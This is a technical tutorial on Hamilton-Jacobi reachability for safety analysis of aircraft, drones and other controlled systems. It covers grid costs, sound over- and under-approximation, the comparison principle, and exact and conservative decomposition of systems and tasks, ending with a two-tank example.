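# Breaking high-dimensional safety analysis into tractable pieces without losing soundness

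## What reachability analysis computes, what it costs and which errors are safe

Reachability analysis is a branch of control engineering that works out where a moving system can end up, or which starting points can lead it to a given outcome. It is used mainly for safety. An engineer defines what counts as failure, and the analysis finds every starting condition from which bad luck or a hostile opponent could cause failure, whatever the controller does. Simulation alone cannot find them all, because each run follows a single course of events and the dangerous one may never be tried. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) begin their tutorial, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, with this shortcoming and say that a verification method has to account for every possible behaviour of the system.

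Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis treats safety as a game between the controller and the disturbances, and solves a partial differential equation to find out which side wins. It grew out of the theory of differential games, which Rufus Isaacs set out in a 1965 book, and it can handle nonlinear motion, bounded disturbances and unsafe regions of any shape. However, the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the system. Solving the equation directly becomes impractical beyond about six variables, and a common model of a single quadrotor drone has thirteen. For larger systems, engineers have to approximate by splitting the system up, leaving variables out, using simpler shapes or training a neural network to estimate the solution. Any of these approximations can err in a harmless direction or a dangerous one.

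### Two aircraft that must not collide

Take two aircraft at the same altitude. One has a pilot whose safety is in question, and the other has a pilot whose intentions nobody knows. The *state* is the list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment: two coordinates and a heading for each aircraft, six numbers in all. The *control* is the input that the first pilot chooses, such as the rate of turn. The *disturbance* is the input that this pilot must withstand, here the other aircraft's rate of turn; in other problems it is wind, or an error in the model. Both inputs have known limits. A function f, the dynamics, gives the rate at which the state x changes under control u and disturbance d:

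dx/dt = f(x, u, d)

Whether the aircraft collide depends only on their relative position and relative heading, so three variables can replace six. Researchers call this three-variable version Air3D, and it has become the field's standard test problem.

The *target set* is the set of states whose reachability we analyze. It can contain states to avoid or states to reach. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires aircraft in en-route airspace to stay five miles apart horizontally, so Bansal and colleagues define their target set as all states in which the aircraft are closer than that.

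The analysis works backwards from the target set. The *backward reachable set* for ten minutes contains the starting states from which the other aircraft can force a loss of separation exactly ten minutes later. The *backward reachable tube* contains the states from which it can force a loss of separation at some point within the ten minutes. If two aircraft are bound to pass within five miles of each other after three minutes and to be far apart again after ten, their starting state is in the tube but not in the set. Safety analysis nearly always needs the tube, because from any state outside it the first pilot can keep five miles clear for the whole period, whatever the other pilot does.

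### The value function and its inequality

Computers handle numbers more easily than yes-or-no questions such as whether a state lies in the tube. The standard level-set method therefore starts with a function g(x) that is zero or negative inside the target set and positive outside. For the aircraft, g can be the current separation minus five miles.

Now let the first pilot try to keep the smallest separation during the flight as large as possible, while an opponent who sets the disturbance tries to make it as small as possible. The *value function* V(τ, x) is the outcome of perfect play on both sides from state x with time τ still to run:

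V(τ, x) = inf over γ, sup over u, of the minimum of g(x(s)) for 0 ≤ s ≤ τ

Here u ranges over the pilot's possible control signals and γ over the opponent's strategies, which are rules for choosing the disturbance in reply to the control so far. The opponent sees the pilot's present choice before replying but cannot look ahead. Real wind does not respond to the pilot's control, but Bansal and colleagues justify giving the opponent this advantage by arguing that, among all the disturbances that might occur, one will happen to be the worst for the control chosen. If V is zero or below, the state is inside the tube.

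Playing the game out separately from every state would be hopeless. Dynamic programming instead yields a condition that V satisfies at each state and time, which Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, write as

max{ ∂V/∂τ − H(x, ∇V), V − g(x) } = 0, with V(0, x) = g(x)

H(x, p) = max over u, min over d, of p · f(x, u, d)

This is the Hamilton–Jacobi variational inequality for the tube. Both entries in the braces must be at most zero, and at least one must equal zero. The starting condition V(0, x) = g(x) holds because, with no time left, the outcome is the present separation. The gradient ∇V gives the rate at which the value changes with each state variable. Multiplying it by the rates in f gives the rate at which the value changes as the aircraft move. The Hamiltonian H is that rate when the pilot makes the best choice and the opponent makes the worst reply for the pilot. ∂V/∂τ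 is the rate at which the value changes as the time left increases. The entry V − g cannot be positive, because the smallest separation over a period that includes the present cannot exceed the present separation. Where V equals g, the present separation is the smallest. Where V is lower than g, the smallest separation is still to come, so the other entry must be zero and the value must change with extra time at the rate H.

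An example with one state variable shows when each entry is zero. One aircraft follows another along the same airway, r miles behind, and the separation rule requires at least 5 miles, so g = r − 5. The pilot can open the gap at up to 1 mile a minute, and the opponent can close it at up to 2. If both play optimally, the gap shrinks by 1 mile a minute, so V = r − 5 − τ. The gradient is 1, H is 1 − 2 = −1, and ∂V/∂τ is also −1, so the first entry is zero and the second is −τ. Over a ten-minute horizon, the tube contains every gap up to 15 miles, compared with 5 miles for the target set. If the pilot can instead open the gap at up to 3 miles a minute, H is +1 and V = g. The second entry is then zero, the first is −1, and the tube is no larger than the target set.

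The solution identifies the unsafe states and also provides a controller. At each state, the pilot's best choice is the control that attains the maximum in H. A designer can therefore let any other controller fly the aircraft, even one that nobody understands, and switch to the computed control when V gets close to zero.

### What a grid costs

The classical solver lays a grid over the states and stores V at every grid point. It starts with g and lengthens the horizon step by step. At each step it estimates the gradient from neighbouring values, computes H, updates V, and keeps the smaller of the old and new values so that the tube never shrinks. With M points per dimension and n state variables, the grid has Mⁿ points. This exponential growth in n is called the curse of dimensionality. At 100 points per dimension and four bytes per value, three state variables need 4 megabytes, six need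 4 terabytes and ten need 400 million terabytes.

Running time grows even faster. The time step must shrink in proportion to the grid spacing to keep the computation numerically stable, so halving the spacing also doubles the number of steps. This multiplies the work by 16 in three dimensions and by 128 in six.

*OptimizedDP* (Bui, Giovanis and colleagues, 2022) reports timings for a solver on a 16-thread desktop processor. A three-variable problem on a grid of 100³ points took about half a second, a four-variable problem on 60⁴ points took 19 seconds, and a six-variable model of an underwater vehicle on 25⁶ points took a day. An older MATLAB toolbox needed more than three minutes for the four-variable problem and could not run the six-variable one. The paper puts the practical limit for a personal computer with 32 gigabytes of memory at six dimensions. With only 25 points per dimension,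 a region 50 miles wide would have one point roughly every two miles, which is coarse for checking a five-mile rule.

Graphics processors have since made these computations much faster but have barely raised the number of dimensions they can handle. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solve Air3D on 51 points per dimension in 8.9 milliseconds on a single workstation card, or 112 times a second. A robot can thus recompute its tube at every control step, whereas earlier systems looked up an answer computed hours or weeks before. An embedded computer small enough for a robot to carry solves the same problem 35 times a second. A pursuit game with four state variables takes 16 milliseconds at 31 points per dimension and 0.22 seconds at 51. That refinement multiplies the number of cells by 7.3 and the time by 13.5, roughly as the rule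 about time steps predicts. In a discussion headed "The 4D ceiling", Weekly and Bayen acknowledge that "we only move the constants", and they recommend splitting larger systems or learning the value function.

Memory is the harder constraint. *HJ-Gauss* (Molu, Renganathan and Cho, 2026) points out that graphics processors reduce computing time, but storage still grows exponentially with the number of state variables, n. At 100 points per dimension, a thousand times the memory allows only one and a half more state variables. The paper instead estimates the value at chosen states from N random samples, without a grid, so storage grows only as N times n. It applies this method to a pursuit game among rockets with 45 state variables. On games small enough to solve on a grid for comparison, the relative error is between 3 and 20 percent. The paper derives a conservative certificate separately,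 because a guarantee also requires knowing the direction of the error, which these percentages don't show.

### Which way an error may fall

If the target set is unsafe, the computed tube must contain the true one, which makes it an *over-approximation*. This is because mistaking an unsafe state for a safe one can lead to the loss of the aircraft, while the opposite error only makes the pilot turn unnecessarily. On the airway, if the correct answer is 15 miles, an answer of 20 wastes airspace and an answer of 10 permits a loss of separation.

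The safe direction of error reverses when the target set is a goal. For example, a drone may have to reach a landing pad before its battery runs out, whatever the wind does. The control now tries to bring the state into the target set and the disturbance tries to keep it out, so the Hamiltonian takes a minimum over the control and a maximum over the disturbance. The tube contains the states from which the drone can guarantee its arrival. If the computed tube wrongly includes a state, the wind can prevent the drone from arriving from there. The computed tube must therefore be an *under-approximation*, meaning that it lies inside the true one.

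The tube is the set of states where V is zero or below, so each requirement determines which sign the error in the value function may have.

| | Avoiding danger | Promising arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Target set | Unsafe states | Goal states |
| What the tube contains | States from which the disturbance can force failure | States from which the control can guarantee arrival |
| Safe approximation of the tube | Over-approximation | Under-approximation |
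| Computed value compared with the true value | Equal or lower | Equal or higher |
| Dangerous mistake | Calling an unsafe state safe | Promising an arrival that the disturbance can prevent |

An approximation is *sound*, or *conservative*, for safety if it never classifies an unsafe state as safe, though it may classify a safe state as unsafe. For reaching a goal, a sound approximation may omit some states from which the goal can be reached, but it must not include any from which it can't. Every method for reducing the computation has to meet the condition that fits its purpose.

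The signs in the table depend on a convention that varies between papers. In *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) use a positive value to mean success in every task, whether the goal is to reach something or avoid it, so the safe error is always to underestimate the value.

We can sometimes tell the direction of an error without knowing its size, as an example from Hirsch and colleagues shows. A point on a line starts at −2 and moves for four seconds with speed u + d, where the control u lies between 0 and 1 and the disturbance d between −1 and 1. It succeeds if it passes through the interval from −1 to 1 or finishes below 1. A disturbance that always pushes left can prevent the passage, and one that always pushes right can prevent the low finish, so the control can guarantee neither task on its own.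 Yet the control always succeeds, because a point that finishes at 1 or above must have crossed the interval on its way. Analysing the two tasks separately and accepting a state only if one of them can be guaranteed therefore rejects some winning states but never accepts a losing one, which makes the method sound for guaranteeing success.

### The comparison principle

In high-dimensional problems that require approximation, we don't have the true value function for comparison. A theorem called the comparison principle still lets us establish the sign of the error.

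Let W be any candidate for the value function, however obtained. Suppose that at every state and every time in the horizon W satisfies

∂W/∂τ − H(x, ∇W) ≤ 0 and W ≤ g(x)

Then W is a *subsolution*, so W ≤ V everywhere and its tube contains the true tube. If instead at every state and time at least one of the two entries is zero or positive, and W ≥ g at τ = 0, then W is a *supersolution*, so W ≥ V and its tube lies inside the true one. The test uses only the dynamics, g and W.

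The reason is easiest to see for smooth functions. If W starts below V and rises, as the horizon lengthens, until the two surfaces first touch, they have the same gradient at the point of contact and hence the same H. W can grow no faster than H. If V is lower than g there, V grows at exactly H, so W cannot overtake it. If V equals g, W cannot exceed V because W ≤ g. A full proof needs more care, partly because real value functions have creases, where the gradient does not exist, such as along the states where a left turn and a right turn serve the pilot equally well. At a crease, mathematicians test the inequality on the derivatives of a smooth function that touches the candidate from above for a subsolution and from below for a supersolution. A function that passes both tests is a *viscosity solution*, and the true value function is the only one.

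The *residual* is the amount by which a candidate fails to satisfy its equation at a point. In the airway example, the first entry for W = r − 5 − 1.5τ is −1.5 + 1 = −0.5 at every state. This candidate is a subsolution, and its ten-minute tube extends to 20 miles, safely past the true 15. For W = r − 5 − 0.5τ the entry is +0.5, and the tube stops at 10 miles, leaving out the dangerous gaps between 10 and 15 miles. Givens and colleagues bound this error by proving that if W meets the condition W ≤ g and its residual nowhere exceeds δ, then W − δτ is a subsolution. Subtracting 0.5τ from the faulty candidate here restores the exact answer.

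The theorem holds under mild conditions. Hirsch and colleagues prove it for games with a disturbance and with moving targets and obstacles, provided H is continuous and does not change too sharply with the state or the gradient. Bounded inputs and reasonably smooth dynamics guarantee this. Liu, Manzie and Dower (2024), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Approach to Ellipsoidal Approximations of Reachable Sets*, apply the single-player version to reachable sets. They use one function above the true value and one below, so the exact set lies between two computed sets. *Relaxing The Hamilton Jacobi Bellman Equation To Construct Inner And Outer Bounds* (2019) constructs the same kind of bounds from what it calls sub-value and super-value functions.

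The theorem's condition is demanding because the inequality must hold everywhere. Liu and colleagues show that it can be enough for it to hold in a local region rather than the whole state space, but even a small region contains infinitely many states. A candidate that satisfies the inequality at a million sampled points may still violate it between them.

### Why a finite grid is not quite sound

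The value computed by a grid solver is guaranteed to approach the true value as the grid spacing shrinks towards zero. At any actual spacing, the solver replaces gradients with differences between neighbouring points, adds some artificial smoothing to keep the calculation stable, and cuts the state space off at the edge of a box. Each of these shifts the value a little, and the convergence guarantee does not ensure that the shift is downwards. Molu and colleagues quote the classical bound that a smoothing term of strength δ moves the solution by at most a constant times the square root of δ, in either direction.

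Weekly and Bayen's tests show how large such shifts can be. On Air3D, where the target lies well inside the box, their solver and an established reference program differ on four cells in roughly 11,200. On the four-variable pursuit game, with both programs at their default settings, their tube was 7.1 to 7.5 percent smaller than the reference. They traced the gap to two choices. Changing how the reference program extends the value beyond the edge of the box shrank its tube by 5.6 percent, and changing the amount of smoothing in their own solver enlarged theirs by 2.1 to 2.3 percent. With both settings matched, the programs agreed to within 0.6 percent. In a collision problem, the dangerous error is a tube that is too small, and the comparison doesn't show which original answer was more accurate. Two programs that make the same choices can also share an error. Switching from double to single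 precision was enough to move up to 0.1 percent of the cells across the boundary in the four-variable games, and Weekly and Bayen advise treating a thin band along the boundary as uncertain.

A verified bound on the error would repair this. If the computed value is within e of the true one at every state, then the states whose computed value is at most e certainly include the whole unsafe tube. For a goal, the matching threshold is −e. Obtaining e is difficult. *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations* (Gim, Yang and Kim, 2026) gives two ways to get a verified bound on the residual in a related problem with random motion. One is to bound the residual over whole cells with interval arithmetic, rounding outwards so that numerical error cannot hide a violation. The other is to evaluate it on a grid and add a proven limit on how much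 it varies between the points. The paper rules out using the largest residual found in a sample. Most published experiments have no such bound and use a fine grid solution as the reference. Givens and colleagues, for example, take an 81³ grid as the ground truth for Air3D. This is reasonable for measuring an error of several percent, but it does not prove that the computed tube contains every unsafe state.

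### Every guarantee is relative to a model

Even an exact solution of the inequality describes only the modeled system. An engineer specifies the dynamics f and the limits on the control and the disturbance, and mistakes in them carry over to the tube. If the opponent on the airway can close the gap at 2.5 miles a minute but the model allows only 2, the true ten-minute tube reaches 20 miles, and the 15-mile tube computed exactly from the model is unsound for the real system.

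A deliberate margin gives some protection against model error. Givens and colleagues prove that if a candidate's residual is at most −ε everywhere under the model, and the true Hamiltonian differs from the modelled one by no more than ε at the candidate's gradients, then the candidate is still a subsolution for the true system. The earlier candidate r − 5 − 1.5τ has a margin of 0.5, which is exactly enough for it to remain a subsolution against the faster opponent. They also tested neural networks trained with margins of 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. In simulated pursuits, they raised the pursuer's speed by a fraction M and cut the evader's by the same fraction, without updating the networks. Collision rates stayed level until M roughly equalled the margin, and then rose. Larger margins made the learned tube less accurate, and its overlap with the true tube fell roughly in proportion to the margin.

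An engineer can also account for doubts about the model by widening the limits on the disturbance. The tube then grows, and if the limits are too wide, it may cover most of the states in which the system has to work. To address this, Weekly and Bayen recompute the tube as estimates of wind, friction or load change, which their solver can do for systems with up to four state variables. The guarantee still no longer holds if a disturbance, such as a gust, exceeds the limits set for it, however fine the grid is.

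## Splitting a system so that the recombined answer is exact

The memory and computation a grid needs depend on how many state variables a single problem contains, so several small problems can need far less of both than one large problem. At 100 points per dimension, no computer could store a ten-variable grid, but two four-variable grids and one two-variable grid need only 800 megabytes together. Splitting the problem is useful only if the solutions to the small problems determine the solution to the large one.

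The recombined answer is exact when the parts of a system do not influence one another. In *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, Chen and Tomlin (2015) analyzed a collision game between two quadrotors. Their model has four variables, the relative position and velocity along each of two axes. Motion along one axis does not affect the other, so they solved a separate two-variable problem for each axis. They compared the recombined boundary with an exact formula at about 24 million points. The largest error was within one grid spacing, and the average error was about a tenth of that.

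Few vehicles can be split into fully independent parts. A car's motion along both axes, for example, depends on its heading, which one steering wheel controls. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016), in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, proved that parts can share state variables, and even controls, and still give the exact answer. Whether the answer is exact depends on the shape of the target set and on whether the system is trying to reach it or avoid it.

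### Self-contained subsystems

Their main example is the Dubins car, a standard model of a vehicle that drives at a constant speed v and can only steer. It has three state variables, the position (p_x, p_y) and the heading θ, and its control is the turn rate ω:

dp_x/dt = v cos θ, dp_y/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = ω

The rate of change of p_x depends on θ but not on p_y, so we can predict p_x and θ from the steering without knowing p_y. This makes (p_x, θ) a *self-contained subsystem*, a group of state variables whose motion depends only on that group and the inputs. (p_y, θ) is another, and the two subsystems share the heading θ.

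In general, the method sorts the state variables into z₁, z₂ and a shared group z_c such that

dz₁/dt = f₁(z₁, z_c, u), dz₂/dt = f₂(z₂, z_c, u), dz_c/dt = f_c(z_c, u)

The subsystems are then (z₁, z_c) and (z₂, z_c). There can be more than two, and z_c can be empty, as in the quadrotor game. The hardest condition to meet is that the motion of z_c may not depend on z₁ or z₂. For example, if a sloped road made the car drift off its heading by an amount that depended on p_x, then θ would depend on p_x, and (p_y, θ) would no longer be self-contained.

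Two operations connect the subsystems with the full system. *Projection* keeps only a subsystem's coordinates, so the state (2, 3, 90°) projects to (2, 90°) in the (p_x, θ) subsystem. *Back-projection* fills in every possible value of the missing coordinate, so the back-projection of (2, 90°) is the line of states with p_x = 2, θ = 90° and any p_y.

Suppose the car must avoid a square obstacle, where |p_x| ≤ 0.5 and |p_y| ≤ 0.5. The condition |p_x| ≤ 0.5 defines a target in the (p_x, θ) subsystem, and its back-projection is an infinitely long strip. The condition on p_y gives a second strip at right angles to the first. The obstacle is the intersection of the two strips, and their union is a cross.

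Many obstacles fit this pattern, but not all. Chen, Herbert and Tomlin (2016) point out in an earlier conference paper, *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition*, that an unsafe set of the intersection type has to be rectangular only in the variables that the subsystems do not share. The rectangle may change with the heading in any way. A round pillar does not fit, so the analysis uses the enclosing square given by the pillar's projections. If the pillar has a radius of 0.5, the analysis counts a car at (0.4, 0.4) as a collision, although the car is 0.57 from the centre and has not hit the pillar. Enlarging the unsafe set can only enlarge the computed reachable set, so the result is still sound.

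The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the state variables into self-contained subsystems.
2. Write the target set as a union or an intersection of back-projected subsystem targets.
3. Compute the backward reachable set of each subsystem on its own small grid.
4. Back-project these sets and combine them with the same operation, union or intersection, as in step 2.

The theorems behind step 4 concern reachable sets, which describe a single final moment. Tubes are harder to recombine because the subsystems may enter their targets at different times.

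### Why the recombination adds no error

Without disturbances, the backward reachable set of an obstacle contains every state from which all controls end in the obstacle at the final time. For the square, this means that every control ends with both p_x and p_y in their ranges. This is equivalent to saying that every control ends with p_x in its range, and every control ends with p_y in its range. Each of these two conditions concerns only one subsystem, because p_y does not affect p_x or θ, and p_x does not affect p_y or θ. A state therefore belongs to the full reachable set exactly when each of its projections belongs to the corresponding subsystem's reachable set. This is Theorem 2 of Chen and colleagues, which states that if the unsafe set is an intersection of back-projections, so is its backward reachable set.

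The argument holds here even though the same steering wheel controls both subsystems, because the driver has to succeed in only one of them. The car misses the square if either coordinate is out of range at the final time, so a driver who can get p_x out of range can steer for that and ignore p_y.

Theorem 1 is the counterpart for goals. If the goal is a union, the system has to end in one subsystem's goal or the other's. Some control achieves this exactly when some control reaches the first goal or some control reaches the second. The full reachable set is therefore the union of the back-projected subsystem sets, again with a shared control. The two theorems are the same result, since avoiding an intersection is the same as reaching the union of the regions outside each strip.

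Even if each of two conditions can be met by some control, there may be no single control that meets both. One turn may bring p_x into range and the opposite turn may bring p_y into range, but the car cannot make both turns at once, so the theorems do not cover the case where the goal is to reach the square. If each subsystem has its own control and neither control affects the shared variables, the two controls can be chosen independently. Chen and colleagues prove that recombination is then exact for both unions and intersections, whether the goal is to reach them or avoid them.

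To illustrate the theorem, suppose the car drives at 1 metre per second, can turn at up to 1 radian per second either way, and starts out facing along the x axis. In half a second it advances between 0.48 and 0.50 metres along x, depending on how sharply it turns, and moves at most 0.12 metres sideways. Under every control, p_x therefore ends in the obstacle's range if it starts between −0.98 and 0, and p_y does if it starts between −0.38 and 0.38. For this heading, the exact reachable set is the rectangle with those sides. A car at (−0.5, 0.45) is outside the rectangle. No steering can get its p_x out of range in time, but a full left turn takes p_y to 0.57, so the car can miss the obstacle.

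To recombine the value functions, we take the larger of the two subsystem values when the unsafe set is an intersection, and the smaller when the goal is a union. This step is exact in the sense that it adds no error of its own. Errors from the subsystem grids remain but do not grow, because if each subsystem value is within e of its true value, so is the recombined value. If both computed subsystem sets contain the true ones, their intersection contains the true intersection, so we can use any sound method for the subsystems, not only a grid, and the recombined set will also be sound.

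### From a car to a ten-variable drone

Chen and colleagues computed the car's reachable set for the square obstacle with and without splitting the system. With 251 grid points per dimension, the full three-dimensional computation took about 80 minutes on a desktop computer, and the split version took about 30 seconds. This 160-fold speed-up is roughly in line with the reduction in grid points, from 15.8 million in the full grid to 126,000 in the two smaller grids combined. The two sets were indistinguishable when plotted on top of each other. The split version may be slightly more accurate, because a grid solver's artificial smoothing increases with the number of dimensions.

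The car example is used to check the theory, because its full solution could already be computed. The method matters more for the two drone models later in the paper. The smaller one describes a quadrotor flying in a vertical plane, with six state variables: horizontal and vertical position, the two velocities, the tilt angle and the tilt rate. An earlier project on backflips had replaced this model with a series of smaller ones, because a six-variable computation was infeasible. The position and velocity along each axis depend on the tilt but not on the other axis, so the model splits into two four-variable subsystems that share the tilt, the tilt rate and both rotor thrusts. The unsafe set, a square two units wide, is an intersection, so Theorem 2 applies even though the subsystems share the thrusts.

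The two subsystem arrays again need only 800 megabytes at 100 points per dimension, and they give the value at any six-variable state without a six-dimensional grid. The paper reports no running times for the drones, but the solver that Bui and colleagues timed handles a four-variable problem in seconds.

The larger model describes a quadrotor near hover with ten state variables. Pitch governs motion along one horizontal axis, roll governs motion along the other, and thrust governs height. The model splits into subsystems of four, four and two variables that share no states, controls or disturbances. Wind pushes on each axis separately, at up to 0.5 metres per second horizontally and 1 vertically. The drone's goal is to be inside a box around the origin along all three axes at once. The recombination is exact because each axis has its own control; the theorems exclude this kind of goal when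 subsystems share controls.

Chen and colleagues had no full solution for either drone to compare their results with, and they could plot only three-dimensional slices of them. Confidence in the results rests on the proofs and on the agreement found for the car.

### What a shared disturbance changes

Now suppose that the same disturbance acts on both subsystems. Two balloons drift along a line in the same wind, which can blow at up to 1 mile an hour in either direction. One starts a mile east of a mast and the other a mile west of it. The unsafe outcome is that both are within half a mile of the mast after an hour. This cannot happen, because the wind moves both balloons equally and they stay two miles apart. But when each balloon is analyzed separately, a west wind could bring one to the mast and an east wind could bring the other, so the recombined answer is "unsafe".

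The split is not exact because it lets the opponent choose a different wind for each subsystem. This makes the opponent stronger than it really is, so the recombined set is an over-approximation, which is sound for avoidance. If the subsystems share a control, however, a split can give the extra freedom to the controller, which makes the error dangerous.

When the goal is a union, a shared disturbance makes the recombined set too small, which again preserves soundness. The set includes a state only if the control can guarantee reaching one particular goal against every disturbance. It leaves out states from which the control can always reach one goal or the other, but the disturbance determines which.

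The following table simplifies the results of Chen and colleagues for backward reachable sets. "Conservative" means they proved that any error is on the safe side. "Unavailable" means that simple recombination gives no guarantee. The results in the columns for separate controls also require that the controls do not affect the shared state variables.

| Task | Shared control, no shared disturbance | Shared control, shared disturbance | Separate controls, no shared disturbance | Separate controls, shared disturbance |
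|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid an intersection | Exact | Conservative | Exact | Conservative |
| Reach a union | Exact | Conservative | Exact | Conservative |
| Avoid a union | Unavailable | Unavailable | Exact | Conservative |
| Reach an intersection | Unavailable | Unavailable | Exact | Conservative |

A disturbance that affects only one subsystem adds no conservatism, because the opponent can choose it independently. Chen and colleagues tested this on the Dubins car by adding one disturbance to each position coordinate and one to the heading, which both subsystems share. The recombined tube extended visibly beyond the one computed in three dimensions when the heading disturbance was on, and matched it when that disturbance was off. They describe the conservatism as slight, but they show it only for this car and give no bound on how large it can become in other systems.

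### Splitting the task

A problem can also be hard because the task has several parts. A robot may have to visit two places in either order, or reach a goal and stay clear of an obstacle from then on. Success depends on what has already happened as well as on the current state. An engineer could add a state variable to record which places the robot has visited, but this makes the grid larger. The alternative is to build the value function of the whole task from those of simpler tasks.

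Researchers first worked out exact splits for a controller with no opponent. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) builds on such results for tasks written in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until". Here a positive value means success. If a lone controller has to reach goals A and B in either order, the value of the task is the larger of two values, one for A then B and one for B then A. The controller picks the better order at the start and keeps to it.

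That rule fails once there is a disturbance. *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert, 2026) gives an example with no control. A point starts at 0 on a line, and for three seconds the disturbance moves it left or right at up to 1 unit per second. The point reaches goal A if it is below 0.5 between seconds 1 and 2, or above −0.5 after second 2. It reaches goal B if it is above −0.5 between seconds 1 and 2, or below 0.5 after second 2. A steady full-speed push to the left produces A and then B, and one to the right produces B and then A, so neither order is certain. Yet the disturbance cannot prevent either goal. To keep the point out of A, for example, it would have to hold the point at 0.5 or above until second 2 and then move it instantly to −0.5 or below. The point therefore always reaches both goals, but the rule based on fixed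 orders wrongly predicts failure.

Their correction postpones the choice of order. Let r_A and r_B be functions that are positive inside the goals, and let V_A and V_B be the values of the ordinary tasks of reaching each goal. Define a new target function

r̃ = max{ min(r_A, V_B), min(r_B, V_A) }

The new target function is positive where the system is in one goal and can still guarantee reaching the other. Hirsch and colleagues prove that the value of reaching this target equals the value of the full task, even against a disturbance. The computation consists of three ordinary reachability problems.

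The paper proves a similar result for reaching a goal while avoiding an obstacle throughout. The usual "reach-avoid" problem ends when the system reaches the goal, so it ignores anything that happens later. In the paper's drug-dosing model, the drug passes from the blood to the kidneys. The treatment works once total exposure in the blood passes a threshold, but the concentration in the kidneys must never become toxic. In simulation, a controller based on the usual formulation met the goal by raising the blood concentration quickly. The drug then reached toxic levels in the kidneys, even when dosing stopped as soon as the goal was met. The corrected computation first finds the states from which the kidney concentration can be kept below the toxic limit for the rest of the period, and it accepts the goal only in those states. The resulting controller met the treatment goal without toxicity.

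### When waiting makes the rest of the task easier

Both results follow from a more general theorem in a later paper by the same team, *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert, 2026). The theorem covers tasks in which the system reaches a goal under some constraint and then carries out a further task. To solve such a problem, one computes the value of the further task by any method, then solves an ordinary reach-avoid problem whose target is the minimum of that value and the goal function r.

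With a disturbance, the theorem needs a monotonicity condition. The requirement "obey the constraint until time s, then carry out the further task" must never become easier to satisfy as s gets later. The condition holds when the further task is to reach more goals before a deadline, because a later start leaves less time. For a sequence of goals with changing constraints, the condition holds if the constraints never become stricter after a goal is reached.

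Hirsch and colleagues show what can happen otherwise. Again, only the disturbance moves the point, which starts at 0 on a line and travels at up to 1 unit per second. The point must visit a checkpoint and then reach the period between seconds 4 and 5, at any position, without entering a hazard. The checkpoint is open twice, to positions below 1.5 between seconds 1 and 2, and to positions below 2.75 between seconds 3 and 4. The hazard covers all positions up to 1.5 from second 2 to second 3, but it matters only if the checkpoint visit has already counted.

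The point always succeeds. If it is below 2.75 at some moment while the checkpoint is open for the second time, that visit counts and the hazard is already over. Otherwise, the disturbance must have pushed it far enough right to stay above 1.5 throughout the hazard, so its early visit counts. However, the split computation cannot count the early visit, because the disturbance could still push the point into the hazard afterward. It cannot rely on the late visit either, because a steady push to the right takes the point past 2.75 before the checkpoint reopens. The recombined value is therefore negative, although the true outcome is success. Waiting has made the rest of the task easier by letting the hazard pass, which the monotonicity condition rules out.

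The proof shows that this error is always conservative. Hirsch and colleagues need monotonicity only to show that the true value is no higher than the recombined one, not to show that it is no lower. Without monotonicity, the method can reject states from which success is certain, but it never accepts states from which the disturbance can prevent success.

Splitting the task does not reduce the number of state variables. A sequence of N goals takes N reach-avoid computations, each over the full state. If the goals can be reached in any order, the algorithm solves one problem for every group of goals that might remain, for a total of 2ᴺ − 1, or 31 for five goals. An engineer cannot simply split each of these problems into subsystems, because the new target depends on a value function of the whole state and may not be a union or an intersection of back-projected sets.

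### From the value function to a controller

A correct value function does not always provide a correct controller. An example from So and colleagues has two states, 0 and 1, and the controller chooses the next state freely, with no deadline for reaching 1. Success remains possible after either choice, so both choices have the same value at every step. A controller that only picks an action with the highest value may therefore choose 0 forever and never reach 1. So and colleagues fix this by having the controller track the history and aim for the best achievable score in the shortest time. A fixed deadline also removes this particular problem, and the results of Hirsch and colleagues all assume one.

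The same value functions can supervise another controller, as a computed tube can. In tests with a small Crazyflie drone, So and colleagues compared a filter that only prevented collisions with one that protected the whole task. The collision filter kept the drone safe but let it fail its task, while the task filter ensured that the drone completed it.

A controller for a composite task also needs a rule for when to switch from one value function to the next. In the dosing example, it switches to pure avoidance once the goal function r is at least as large as the value of staying safe from then on. Hirsch and colleagues warn that such a rule may behave badly when the value functions are inaccurate, as those learned by neural networks often are.

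## When the recombined answer calls unsafe states safe

When subsystems share a control, the exactness theorems do not cover two tasks: avoiding a union of unsafe sets and reaching an intersection of goals. For these tasks, recombination can classify an unsafe state as safe, or a state that cannot reach the intersection as one that can. This can happen when each subsystem has a control that succeeds but the controls disagree, because the system can apply only one of them. Researchers call the states where this makes the recombined value wrong *leaking corners*.

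### Two tanks and one pump

Two water tanks hold x and y litres. Each drains at half a litre per second, and a pump moves water between them at a rate u of up to 1 litre per second in either direction:

dx/dt = u − 0.5, dy/dt = −u − 0.5, |u| ≤ 1

The unsafe outcome is that either tank runs dry, so the unsafe set is the union of x ≤ 0 and y ≤ 0.

Each tank is a self-contained subsystem. Analyzed alone, the x tank is safe forever from any positive level, because u = 1 fills it at half a litre per second, and the y tank is equally safe, because u = −1 fills it. The split analysis therefore certifies every state in which both tanks hold some water. But the pump only moves water between the tanks, so the total x + y falls at 1 litre per second whatever the pump does. From (0.4, 0.4) the total reaches zero after 0.8 seconds, so at least one tank must be dry by then. The controller can do no better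 than switch the pump off, which makes both tanks run out together.

The values show how large the error is. At every horizon, the two subsystem values are simply x and y, and for an unsafe union the recombined value is the smaller of them. The true value is

V(τ, x, y) = min{ x, y, (x + y − τ)/2 }

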